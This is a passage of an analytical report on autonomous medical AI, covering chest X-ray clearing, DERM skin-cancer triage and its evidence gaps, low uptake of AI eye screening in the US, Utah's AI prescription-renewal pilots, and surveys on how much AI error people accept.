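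Better software could clear more films, but only up to the share that are normal. That was 28% in the Danish hospitals and 48% in Oulu, so this kind of automation suits primary care better than hospitals with many sick patients. Oxipit could also lower the threshold, but the software would then miss more findings, some of which might be serious. Keski-Filppula and colleagues describe an earlier study of another algorithm in which 4 of 584 cleared films had critical findings, including two lung masses. In a later Danish study of 1,961 patients, reported by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the AI's misses were on average more clinically severe than the radiologists'.

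All three ChestLink studies used films that radiologists had already reported. They predict what would happen if the software worked alone, but no patient's care depended on the software. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* reports that the Danish researchers suggested a larger trial in live use as the next step, with radiologists still reviewing the films the software cleared.

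### DERM and the urgent skin cancer queue

British family doctors make 1.2 million dermatology referrals a year, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, but only 6% of those patients have it. A 2021 report listed 659 consultant dermatologists in England's National Health Service (NHS) and 159 full-time vacancies. People with painful conditions such as psoriasis wait longer as a result.

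DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, sorts the urgent referrals. A nurse or medical photographer photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. The software assigns the lesion to one of a fixed list of types, choosing the most dangerous if it has features of several. If the result is benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice on when to come back. If it is cancer or a precancerous condition, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes the product as authorized to make these decisions without oversight. DERM cannot assess lesions under hair, on the palms or soles, or around the nails, and about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible.

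The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. In its 2024 draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, NICE called for more research before any NHS use. After objections, a review panel decided that the committee had not followed NICE's own rules for early-use decisions, and would have recommended DERM if it had. The final guidance of May 2025 therefore allows hospitals to use DERM for three years while they collect evidence. They must monitor its accuracy, and a clinician must review the result for anyone with black or brown skin, because the studies included few such patients. NICE reviewed these recommendations in March 2026 and left them unchanged.

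The panel reversed itself on procedural grounds, and the evidence on accuracy remains mixed. In one study, DERM's sensitivity for cancer was 94.0%, compared with 97.0% for dermatologists working from photographs. In another, it was 96.0%, compared with 93.8% for a dermatologist who saw the patient. Neither study tested whether DERM and the dermatologists were equivalent. DERM's specificity was about the same as that of dermatologists using photographs (73.3% and 71.9%), but far below that of dermatologists who saw patients (45.0% and 77.4%). A hospital that already assesses photographs remotely may therefore gain little from the software.

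Many hospitals still have a clinician check each proposed discharge (a "second read"). NICE reports that second readers at two NHS trusts (the organizations that run hospitals) overturned 40 to 50% of the discharges. Its outside assessors estimated that a second read could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the approval step's benefits and drawbacks. Among 1,000 referrals that include 60 cancers, DERM alone would discharge about 660 people, including 3 with cancer, if its specificity were 70%, as at those two trusts. Second readers would catch about 2 of the 3 and keep roughly 260 to 330 people on the urgent pathway, nearly all of them without cancer. That is 150 people or more for each cancer caught. Some patients would accept this trade-off, since melanoma can kill, but it would undo much of the reduction in dermatologists' workload. The assessors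 thought autonomous use might halve the number of eligible patients who go on to a dermatologist. If second readers overturned half the discharges, the reduction would be only about a quarter.

So the DERM figures support Kapoor's argument that approval cancels much of the benefit, but they give less support to the idea that removing approval would relieve the shortage. The company, quoted in Clinical Trials Arena, says DERM has cut urgent face-to-face appointments by more than 63% at its partner hospitals. But NICE's experts pointed out that a patient whose rash isn't cancer still needs a diagnosis. If DERM moves that patient from the urgent queue to the ordinary one, a dermatologist still has to see them later. Patients who don't trust the result may also go back to their family doctor.

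Carson, Fleming and colleagues compared public data from 24 NHS trusts before and after they introduced an AI system for sorting skin lesions, in *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times*. The share of patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis did not improve consistently, with waits getting better at some trusts and worse at others. Other changes at the same hospitals could have hidden a benefit, and trusts that kept a second reader would have had less to gain. Still, if a lack of specialists' time was delaying diagnosis, a 63% cut in urgent appointments should show up in waiting times.

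### Cancers that nobody counts

Estimates of how many cancers DERM misses depend on what happens to the people it clears. Patients the software flags see a specialist and usually get a definite diagnosis, but those it clears usually get no further test, so the clinic never learns whether the result was right.

Suppose software assesses 1,000 lesions, of which 60 are cancers, and flags 54 of the 60, for a true sensitivity of 90%. Specialists confirm those 54, and the six patients whose cancers it missed go home. If two of them come back to the same clinic during the study, the clinic knows of 56 cancers and calculates a sensitivity of 96%. If none comes back, it calculates 100%.

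*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (2023), the company's report on DERM at two NHS trusts, counted a miss only when a patient whom DERM had discharged returned to the pathway with a diagnosis of cancer. None had, so it reported a sensitivity of "100% to date". This method would not have counted cancers that another hospital found or that had not yet grown enough to worry the patient. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) published a critical commentary. In its *Response*, the company conceded that the criticism was partly correct about attrition bias, the distortion caused by patients dropping out of the data, but denied that it substantially undermined the results. The company had final outcomes for 8,500 lesions, including more than 1,100 cancers.

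More data doesn't solve this problem if the outcomes are still missing. The company later gave NICE data on 85,955 lesions and reported a sensitivity of 97%, but only 27,747 of those lesions had the final outcomes needed to calculate it. A 2026 conference poster, *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, gives sensitivities of 94.6% to 98.1% for different types of lesion, and all of its authors are affiliated with the company.

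*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* covers the first three months of DERM at a hospital department in North West England, where the software had a sensitivity of 95.3% and the dermatologists 88.5%. This is the most encouraging comparison with clinicians so far. But the study measured both mainly against laboratory diagnoses, which exist only for lesions that someone decided to sample. Cancers that both the software and the doctors thought harmless would be missing from both figures. The comparison could still be roughly right, even if both sensitivities are too high.

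The most direct remedy would be to have dermatologists examine a random sample of cleared patients. If 1% of them had cancer, finding ten missed cancers would take about 1,000 examinations, each using time that the software was meant to save. Looking up every discharged patient in a cancer registry a year or two later would take less of the dermatologists' time. The Swedish breast screening trial used a similar method, counting interval cancers to measure how many cancers each arrangement had missed.

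Changes in patients and software also make service data hard to interpret. Skin Analytics replaced one version of DERM with another partway through the study at the two trusts. If family doctors start referring more people with harmless moles, a hospital's discharge rate will rise even if the software works as before. In a before-and-after comparison, that rise would look like an effect of the software.

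### Eye screening that few American clinics used

Autonomous eye screening has better evidence than ChestLink or DERM, and US clinics have been able to use it since 2018. It has had its own billing code since January 2021, so researchers can count how often clinics charge for it.

Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, describes a study of records from nearly 5 million people with diabetes at 62 US healthcare organizations. Clinics billed for AI screening 3,440 times between 2021 and 2023, and the screening reached about 0.09% of patients with diabetes. The rate was 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023.

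*Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI through U.S. insurance claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports rapid growth in a different database, but also from a very low level. The database contained 15,097 claims for AI eye screening between January 2021 and June 2023. Even if the true number were ten times higher, clinics would have screened fewer than one in 500 Americans with diabetes each year. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16 million privately insured adults received 14,133 AI services of all kinds from 2018 to 2023, three quarters of them heart scans.

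Eyes On Eyecare's *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system* (2025) describes a review of 17 studies of EyeArt, a rival to LumineticsCore. The reviewers attributed its low use to low payments combined with the cost of cameras and of connecting the software to clinics' computer systems. Poor accuracy is unlikely to be the reason, since the review found a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 81%.

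KFF Health News' *As AI Eye Exams Prove Their Worth, Lessons for Future Tech Emerge* reports that a camera can cost up to $20,000. In 2021, Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, paid $45.36 per test, and private insurers paid more. At Medicare's rate, a clinic would need about 440 tests to pay for the camera, excluding software and staff. The article also reports that security checks and integration took about a year at Stanford, and staff then had to learn to take photographs that the software could grade. The test checks for only one disease, which may also deter some doctors.

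Payment can't be the whole explanation. Hutton reports that use of older remote screening, in which a person grades the photographs, grew by 185% between 2021 and 2023, although clinics were paid less per test for it. Those clinics also needed cameras. They apparently found it easier to send photographs to a human grader than to buy software that made the grader unnecessary.

The low uptake matters for the argument about the shortage because hardly anyone benefited for years, even though the software worked and regulators did not require a clinician to review its results. Part of the difficulty is that the clinic pays for the camera, while eye specialists elsewhere save the time. An informatics manager at Nebraska Medicine told KFF Health News that extra screening and the resulting referrals to specialists helped the camera pay for itself. That is good for patients with undetected disease,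 but it means the business case depends on giving specialists more work.

The need may also be smaller than supporters of automation suggest. The American Diabetes Association's chief scientific officer told KFF Health News that about 60% of people with diabetes have a yearly eye exam, far above the 15.3% in insurance claims. At 60% coverage, the software in the earlier worked example had no advantage once some patients missed follow-up. The software would still help people who don't get a yearly exam. Almost half the patients screened by AI in Hutton's report were Black, compared with about a quarter of those who had other eye imaging. But more than 80% of the AI patients lived in the South, so the difference may reflect the choices of a few health systems there.

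These billing data end in 2023, and use has probably grown since. Retinal Physician reports that AEYE Health has expanded its software's connection to Epic, a widely used medical record system, which should make installation easier. The maker of LumineticsCore now reports more than 1,000 clinics, up from the roughly 600 sites it reported to KFF Health News. One early user, a group of clinics in Southern California, did about 700 tests in a year. If each of those 1,000 clinics did as many, they would screen less than 2% of the 38 million Americans with diabetes a year.

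## Utah's pilots of AI prescribing

ChestLink, DERM and the eye screening systems decide whether a patient needs a specialist. Utah has agreed to let software authorize prescriptions, starting with routine renewals of medicines such as lisinopril.

The permission comes from a regulatory sandbox, in which a government relaxes specified rules for a supervised, time-limited test. In 2024, Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run one. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can sign an agreement with a company only if the agency that regulates the field signs too. In medicine, that is usually the state's Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement suspends particular rules for one company and one product for up to 12 months, with up to two extensions, so the state can learn whether to change the rules. According to the National Law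 Review, earlier agreements covered ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions.

Doctronic, which offers AI health advice and video visits with doctors, signed its agreement with Utah in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot in January 2026. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, the state's licensing division will not act against the company for letting AI authorize prescription renewals, or discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on those renewals, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient. The office tells the public that a physician's name on each prescription puts an accountable practitioner behind it, but the agreement limits how far the state can hold that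 physician accountable. Patients can still sue. The agreement binds only the state, and whether federal law permits AI prescribing is a separate dispute.

### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

The agreement lists about 190 drugs, including contraceptives and treatments for high blood pressure (such as lisinopril), asthma, depression and diabetes. The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

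A patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside verification company. They then photograph the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches the patient's. It also checks Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a clinician.

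If the records match, the patient answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it works, any side effects, and which other drugs and supplements they take. The questions also cover allergies, changes in health and whether the patient has had the recommended blood tests. The software then applies clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or escalates the request. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. After a limited number of renewals of any one drug, the patient must see a Utah clinician, in person or by video.

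The agreement reduces physician review in three phases. In phase 1, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, so a clinician is in the loop. In phase 2, the software sends renewals directly and physicians review all of them afterward, so a clinician is on the loop. In phase 3, physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month, and no clinician looks at the rest.

Phase 1 was originally to cover the first 250 patients, and phase 2 the next 1,000. The state later changed phase 1 to 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, and each group now advances separately once the office approves. If the groups match the classes in the agreement's drug list, of which there are at least nine, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before all the groups can advance. Testing each group is a clear improvement, because 250 renewals of allergy tablets would provide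 little evidence about heart drugs. There will still be little evidence on individual drugs, since the cardiovascular class contains more than 30 and 250 renewals would average at most about eight per drug.

The agreement also specifies what the company must measure, but not how good the results must be. For instance, it calls for a benchmark for agreement between physicians and the AI but gives no figure. The decision to advance therefore depends largely on the office's judgment.

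Several early accounts described the pilot as if it had already reached its last phase. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reported in January that AI would renew prescriptions without physician involvement, though the same article also mentioned the initial physician review. *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Origo, stated in October that a physician still had to approve every renewal. The pilot's 12-month term was about to end, and the office's public guidance in late October still described any extension as a decision it had yet to make. The pilot therefore appears to have tested AI with a clinician in the loop during its first year.

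### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 69% of those escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. The table applies these percentages to 100 requests.

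| AI's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | 72 | 66 | 6 |
| Escalate | 28 | 19 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 15 |

The six renewals in the top row matter most for safety. With a clinician on the loop, they would have gone to the pharmacy before the physician asked for a blood test. In phase 3, probably none of the six would have come up for review.

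Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a higher figure of 97%, which is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians thought appropriate. A second physician reviewed the case when the first wanted more information. The second physician therefore agreed with the AI in about two thirds of those cases.

The second review shows that many of the disputes were matters of opinion, but it could only raise the AI's score, because nobody rechecked the 91% of cases that the first physician had approved. If second physicians had questioned just 5% of those, both physicians would have supported renewal in only about 86% of cases. The 91% is the fairer measure of how often one doctor agrees with Doctronic's software, since the 97% includes every case in which either the first or the second doctor agreed.

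Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The pilot's phase doesn't settle the number either, because a pilot still in phase 1 would probably have had fewer than 250 patients under the original agreement but could have had many more under the newer rule. The number matters because, if physicians reviewed 100 recommended renewals, an observed agreement of 91% is compatible with a true rate of about 84% to 95%. With 1,000 renewals, the range would be 89% to 93%.

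The 28% escalation rate is close to the 30% assumed in the earlier example. If it held in phase 3, physicians would handle 28 escalated requests out of every 100 and review another 4 to 7 afterward, so they would see about a third of all requests. In phase 2 they would still review every case, only later. Any relief from the clinician shortage would therefore come almost entirely from phase 3, which has the least checking.

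Doctronic could save physicians more time by escalating fewer cases. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz, a physician, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, based on cases where physicians found it overcautious. The state said it was in no rush for that. If Doctronic adjusts the software, the 91% will apply only to an older, more cautious version, and physicians would need to check the new version's recommendations before it acts alone.

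### Why agreement with Doctronic's physicians is weak evidence

The physicians who reviewed these cases work with Doctronic. The company needs good results to advance to later phases, which will also require less of its physicians' time. The reviewers did object to 9% of the renewals, and their ties to the company don't mean that they approved bad ones. But a health authority would not normally let a drug company's own doctors decide whether its drug had worked.

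A more basic problem is that the reviewing physicians judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient taking lisinopril has had kidney trouble since their last visit, but the software doesn't ask about it or the patient doesn't mention it. The physician sees a history with no kidney trouble and approves the renewal. The pilot records this as agreement, although both the physician and the AI are wrong. Automation bias could also lead reviewers to agree with the AI's mistakes if they see its recommendation before making up their own minds.

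In a better test, outside physicians would decide on the same requests with each patient's full medical record but without seeing the AI's answer. Evaluators could also insert invented cases with a known danger, such as a recent high potassium result, to measure how often the software and the reviewers catch it. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has begun an independent review.

Doctronic's earlier evidence has a similar weakness. In its proposal to the state, the company cited its own study of 500 urgent care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. The gap could arise because many illnesses need similar treatment, or because the standard for matching plans was loose. The pilot's 91% is lower but more relevant, because urgent care visits differ from renewals, where the main danger is that something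 has changed since the last prescription. Neither set of figures supports Oskowitz's claim, quoted by Becker's Hospital Review, that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor."

### The licensing board asks for a halt

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. The board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It argued that every renewal requires clinical judgment, even if it looks harmless, because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions, adjust the dose and make sure the drug still works. Without these checks, a patient can stay on an outdated treatment for years.

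The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials wrote that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the program already met the usual standard of care. Several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and the office's director, Zach Boyd, had explained it to the board in March. Officials also wrote that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed, that the board's role is advisory, and that it should have made such a decision in a public meeting.

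The reply is a good reason not to stop phase 1. It is a much weaker answer to the board's main worry, renewals that no physician has assessed, because the safeguard it relies on disappears in phase 2. The board's argument is also incomplete, because the board describes how a physician should handle a renewal but offers no evidence of how often physicians actually do this.

Later events suggest the board should have been involved earlier. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly questioned several drugs on the list, and the state has since removed two of them: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache tablets. The experts who reviewed the list before launch had some risky drugs removed but left these two in. The office and the board now have a joint working group. Doctors' organizations remained uneasy, and in June the American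 College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

### Should the software have to see the medical record?

A record of dispensed drugs shows what a patient collected from the pharmacy and when, but it doesn't contain blood tests, blood pressure readings or a note that a doctor stopped the drug last month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set out its view of this problem on May 6 in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

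Much of the memorandum compares Doctronic with the usual ways patients get renewals. Clinicians covering for colleagues in busy practices often work through a queue of requests and only glance at recent tests. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. Most states let pharmacists dispense an emergency refill when they can't reach the prescriber. In Utah, a pharmacist can supply 30 days' worth, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorization. The office concluded that requiring full records would hold the AI to a standard that several of the usual ways of getting a renewal don't meet.

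The comparison is fair in principle, since patients choose between real services rather than ideal ones. But the office acknowledged that national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited, so nobody knows how good the alternatives are. It also acknowledged that these alternatives have compensating advantages. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. Past records also matter most in long-term treatment, which is the kind Doctronic renews. An emergency refill usually covers a short gap, whereas Doctronic can supply 90 days of medication and then renew again.

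The office considered three options:

- Under option A, Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it obtained the patient's record from another provider or the patient accepted a free video appointment.
- Under option B, Doctronic would have to recommend one of these on the first or second visit, but patients could decline, and the company would record why.
- Option C would change nothing.

It chose B, which encourages people to share their records but doesn't require it. It worried that a strict rule would exclude the people who most need another way to get their drugs, and cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also expected to learn what stops people from sharing their records by recording why they decline.

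The weakest claim in the reasoning is that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most. The office lists kidney tests as relevant to metformin and some blood pressure drugs, liver tests as relevant to statins, and thyroid tests as useful too. Doctronic's list includes metformin, several statins, the blood pressure drug lisinopril, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The memorandum also lists physician review in phase 1 as a reason that mandatory records would add little safety. That reason will no longer apply once the software sends renewals directly, so the office should reconsider the question before then. One option between A and B could be to require a recent blood test for drugs such as lisinopril but not for allergy tablets.

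The office took that approach with several drugs that board members had questioned. Besides removing flecainide, it proposed:

- Before each renewal of the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the software must ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and planned procedures. Any worrying answer goes to a physician. Patients also need current laboratory results on file, a physician visit at about 90 days and a physician's review twice a year after that.
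- The software may not renew short courses of steroids such as prednisone by itself. Patients who take prednisone long term must see a physician at 60 days and every three months afterward.
- Patients who take chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure, need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first renewal and a physician visit at 90 days.

These rules would probably prevent some harm, but they also reduce the clinician time that automation can save on these drugs. That trade is sensible for a blood thinner. The proposal has no similar rule for lisinopril, although patients taking it also need blood tests.

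The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which asserted that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice." It wanted that clause deleted and not replaced. It also wanted Doctronic to stop denying that renewals create a doctor–patient relationship, and to stop capping damages for claims about renewals at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The disclaimers were hard to reconcile with Doctronic's claim to do a physician's work, especially since Becker's Hospital Review had reported in January that the company carried malpractice insurance holding the AI to the same standard as a physician.

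### Stricter thresholds at Legion and Nolla

Utah's later agreements contain the numerical thresholds that Doctronic's agreement lacked. Legion Health's pilot covers renewals of psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of the agreement, the software may not renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must escalate immediately if a patient is pregnant or shows signs of suicidal thinking, mania or severe side effects. The office presents the pilot as a response to a shortage of mental health care that affects up to 500,000 residents.

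Nolla Health, which began in October 2026, goes beyond renewing prescriptions. Its app scores a patient's acne from photographs of the face at five angles, takes a medical history and chooses a first treatment. It can prescribe only eight creams and gels, and only to adults with mild or moderate acne. It excludes some patients, including those who are pregnant. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the app costs about $5 a month and specially mixed medicines about $50, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical visit to a dermatologist. Nolla was the first of these companies to meet with the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

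| Pilot | Physicians approve each case | Physicians review each case afterward | Later monthly sample | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5 to 10% | No figure in the original agreement |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample | Above 98%, then above 99% |
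| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail both of the newer tests, while its 97% rate would pass Nolla's but not Legion's. Whether a company advances can therefore depend on how agreement is defined.

Legion's threshold allows at most 4 disagreements in the first 250 requests. Software with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass by chance about one time in eight. The high threshold may also encourage lenient review, because a fifth disagreement would keep the company from advancing. In the Doctronic pilot, second physicians overruled the first in about two thirds of disputed cases, which suggests that two doctors often differ about the same renewal. If two independent doctors would agree less than 98% of the time, 98% agreement between a company's reviewers and its software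 may mean the reviewers are lenient.

Nolla has two physicians review each early prescription, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary of the agreements. The other condition is that the software must never miss a hard stop, which is a patient it should refuse and send to a physician. This measures safety better than overall agreement does, because two doctors can reasonably prefer different acne creams but should agree on which patients to refuse. But there could be very few such patients. If only 10 of the first 100 patients should be refused and the software refuses all 10, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

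That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla is testing a harder decision than Doctronic is, but with much safer drugs. A good result would therefore support letting software choose an acne cream, but it would provide little evidence about whether software should renew a blood thinner.

### What 250 safe cases can prove

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious harm, either from Doctronic or from the public, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

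A clean record in a small pilot is limited evidence of safety. If each renewal has a probability *p* of causing serious harm, the chance of seeing no serious harm in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the rule already used for audits, that the highest rate of serious harm compatible with a clean record is about 3/*n*.

| Cases with no serious harm | Highest compatible rate of serious harm | Patients harmed per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
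|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate is probably far below these limits, since most renewals of common drugs are harmless, but a trial of 250 cases is too small to show that. It would usually miss a system that is dangerous for one patient in a thousand, though it could detect one that is dangerous for one patient in fifty, because such a system would almost certainly harm someone in the trial.

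Even the 0.24% limit is too low, because a physician approves the first 250 cases and their outcomes reflect the AI and the physician together. The AI acts first only in the next 1,000 cases, and the limit for those alone is 0.3%.

The calculation also assumes that someone would notice the harm, which is as doubtful here as it was for the cancers that DERM misses. If lisinopril damages a patient's kidneys two months after a renewal, a hospital may treat the patient without learning that an AI was involved. Doctronic has to report harm that it becomes aware of, but that duty doesn't require it to look for harm.

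The pilot's design is still reasonable, because a gradual start limits how many patients a bad system could hurt, and 250 cases can reveal obvious faults. But completing phase 2 would not prove that the system is safe. Utah's commerce commissioner, Margaret Busse, hopes that other states will recognize Utah's validations, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). If they do, renewals could reach 100,000 patients based on evidence from about a thousand.

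### Benefits still to be measured

Three months into the pilot, the office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of the measurements for later phases. It had heard that patients liked getting answers at any hour and in several languages, and that some pharmacists found the service convenient. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts." This suggests that patients find the service useful, but it doesn't show that they take their drugs more regularly or stay healthier.

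Doctronic and the state both argue that the potential benefit is large, citing an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because patients don't take their medicines as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, which for him includes both cost and having no refills left. Quicker renewals help people whose prescriptions have run out, but not those who can't afford the drug or who stop taking it because of side effects.

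The effect on clinicians' time is equally uncertain. In phase 1, a Doctronic physician reviews a request that the patient's own doctor might otherwise have handled, so the work moves from one doctor to another. The state's defense of the pilot also weakens the argument that automation would ease the shortage. If clinicians usually approve renewals after a quick look, as the memorandum suggests, automating a renewal saves them little time. It would save more time if patients otherwise had to book an appointment.

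Writing prescriptions that last a year is a simpler way to cut the work than using AI. According to an American Medical Association article cited in Doctronic's proposal, this can save physicians two hours a day, although patients may also go longer without anyone checking their treatment. A useful trial would compare AI renewal with both year-long prescriptions and current practice, and would record clinicians' time, missed doses and hospital admissions in each group.

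Utah has expanded the program. August AI, a third renewal pilot, will have outside evaluators, better access to medical records and a formula for rating each drug's risk, which Boyd described as lessons from the earlier pilot. Two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, have also signed agreements to test AI tools. Intermountain's chief strategy officer, Dan Liljenquist, said that up to 40% of today's providers will have retired by 2035 and that training has not kept pace. Health systems have an advantage over Doctronic in running such tests because they already hold their patients' records. If they tried AI renewals, they could find out how many patients later had an abnormal blood test or a hospital stay.

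## Surveys of how much error people will accept from AI

Whether 98% agreement with physicians is good enough for Legion's software, or 95% for Nolla's, depends partly on how many mistakes people will accept. Some researchers ask respondents for an acceptable error rate, the highest they would tolerate from a person or a machine. Others ask people to choose between imaginary services and use the choices to estimate how much a human's involvement is worth to them.

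### Acceptable error rates in a Danish hospital

A radiology department in Copenhagen introduced AI that diagnosed knee osteoarthritis from X-rays and directed patients to treatment, with a specialist reading the images later. The AI misdiagnosed its first patient. The team was surprised by how skeptical this made them and realized they didn't know how many mistakes to allow. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) put the question to staff at a morning meeting, including radiologists, radiographers and secretaries. On average, the staff would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from humans and 6.8% from AI.

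The difference is less certain than it looks. Of the 45 people who answered, the researchers excluded one who would have accepted a 30% error rate from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would cut the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3, which would probably not be statistically significant, based on a rough calculation from the published figures. Everyone answered the question about humans first, and no one answered as a patient.

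Neither limit matches the error rates measured on these X-rays. In earlier research, human readers differed from experts on 10 to 14% of knees, and this AI made errors on 13%. A hospital that enforced the 6.8% limit would switch off the AI and give the work back to people who make about as many mistakes. Lenskjold and colleagues conclude that AI doesn't necessarily need a lower acceptable error rate than humans if it maintains reasonable standards and helps short-staffed departments. The survey doesn't show whether the colleagues they questioned would agree, because neither question mentioned workload.

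A single acceptable error rate also doesn't show whether people mind missed diagnoses more than false alarms. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. In the survey, 46.5% preferred an AI that misses almost nothing but often raises false alarms, while 36.3% preferred one that rarely raises false alarms but sometimes misses a diagnosis. The more popular choice would send more healthy people to specialists, who are already scarce. Seven in ten also preferred an accurate AI whose reasoning they could follow to a more accurate one whose reasoning they couldn't, so many patients would accept extra errors in return for an explanation.

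### What people want in return for giving up the clinician

Busch and colleagues also asked who should make a diagnosis if AI and physicians were equally accurate. Only 4.4% chose AI alone, and 72.9% wanted the two to work together with the physician deciding. Support for AI alone was higher in the Global South (7.7%) than in the Global North (2.6%). The question gave people no reason to choose AI alone, because the AI was no more accurate and no quicker than a physician. The respondents had also already reached a hospital. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a review of studies, found that most cancer patients prefer a physician who uses AI, but some would trust AI alone if it were more accurate.

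In a choice experiment, respondents repeatedly pick between two services that differ in several features, and researchers estimate how much of one feature people would give up for another. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, asked 802 Australians eligible for breast screening to make ten such choices each. At present, two radiologists read each mammogram, and women wait about two weeks for the result. Respondents wanted their results 10 days sooner to accept AI in place of one radiologist, 21 days sooner if AI decided which scans a specialist examined, and 39 days sooner if AI read every scan alone.

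To make up for removing both radiologists, the average respondent would need results 39 days sooner, which is impossible when the wait is 14 days. Better accuracy wouldn't be enough either, because the study estimates that improving the AI from better than 75% of radiologists to better than all of them would offset less than half of the loss.

Respondents were deeply split around this average, though. About 40% cared most about accuracy and had no clear objection to AI reading scans alone. Another 42% strongly opposed it. The remaining 18% objected most to a foreign company owning the software, but according to the model they also preferred less accurate AI, which suggests that its estimates for this group are unreliable. Across the whole sample, the average respondent would have waited 28 more days for results to have the health department own the algorithm instead of a foreign company.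 Some of the apparent distrust of AI may therefore be directed at whoever profits from it.

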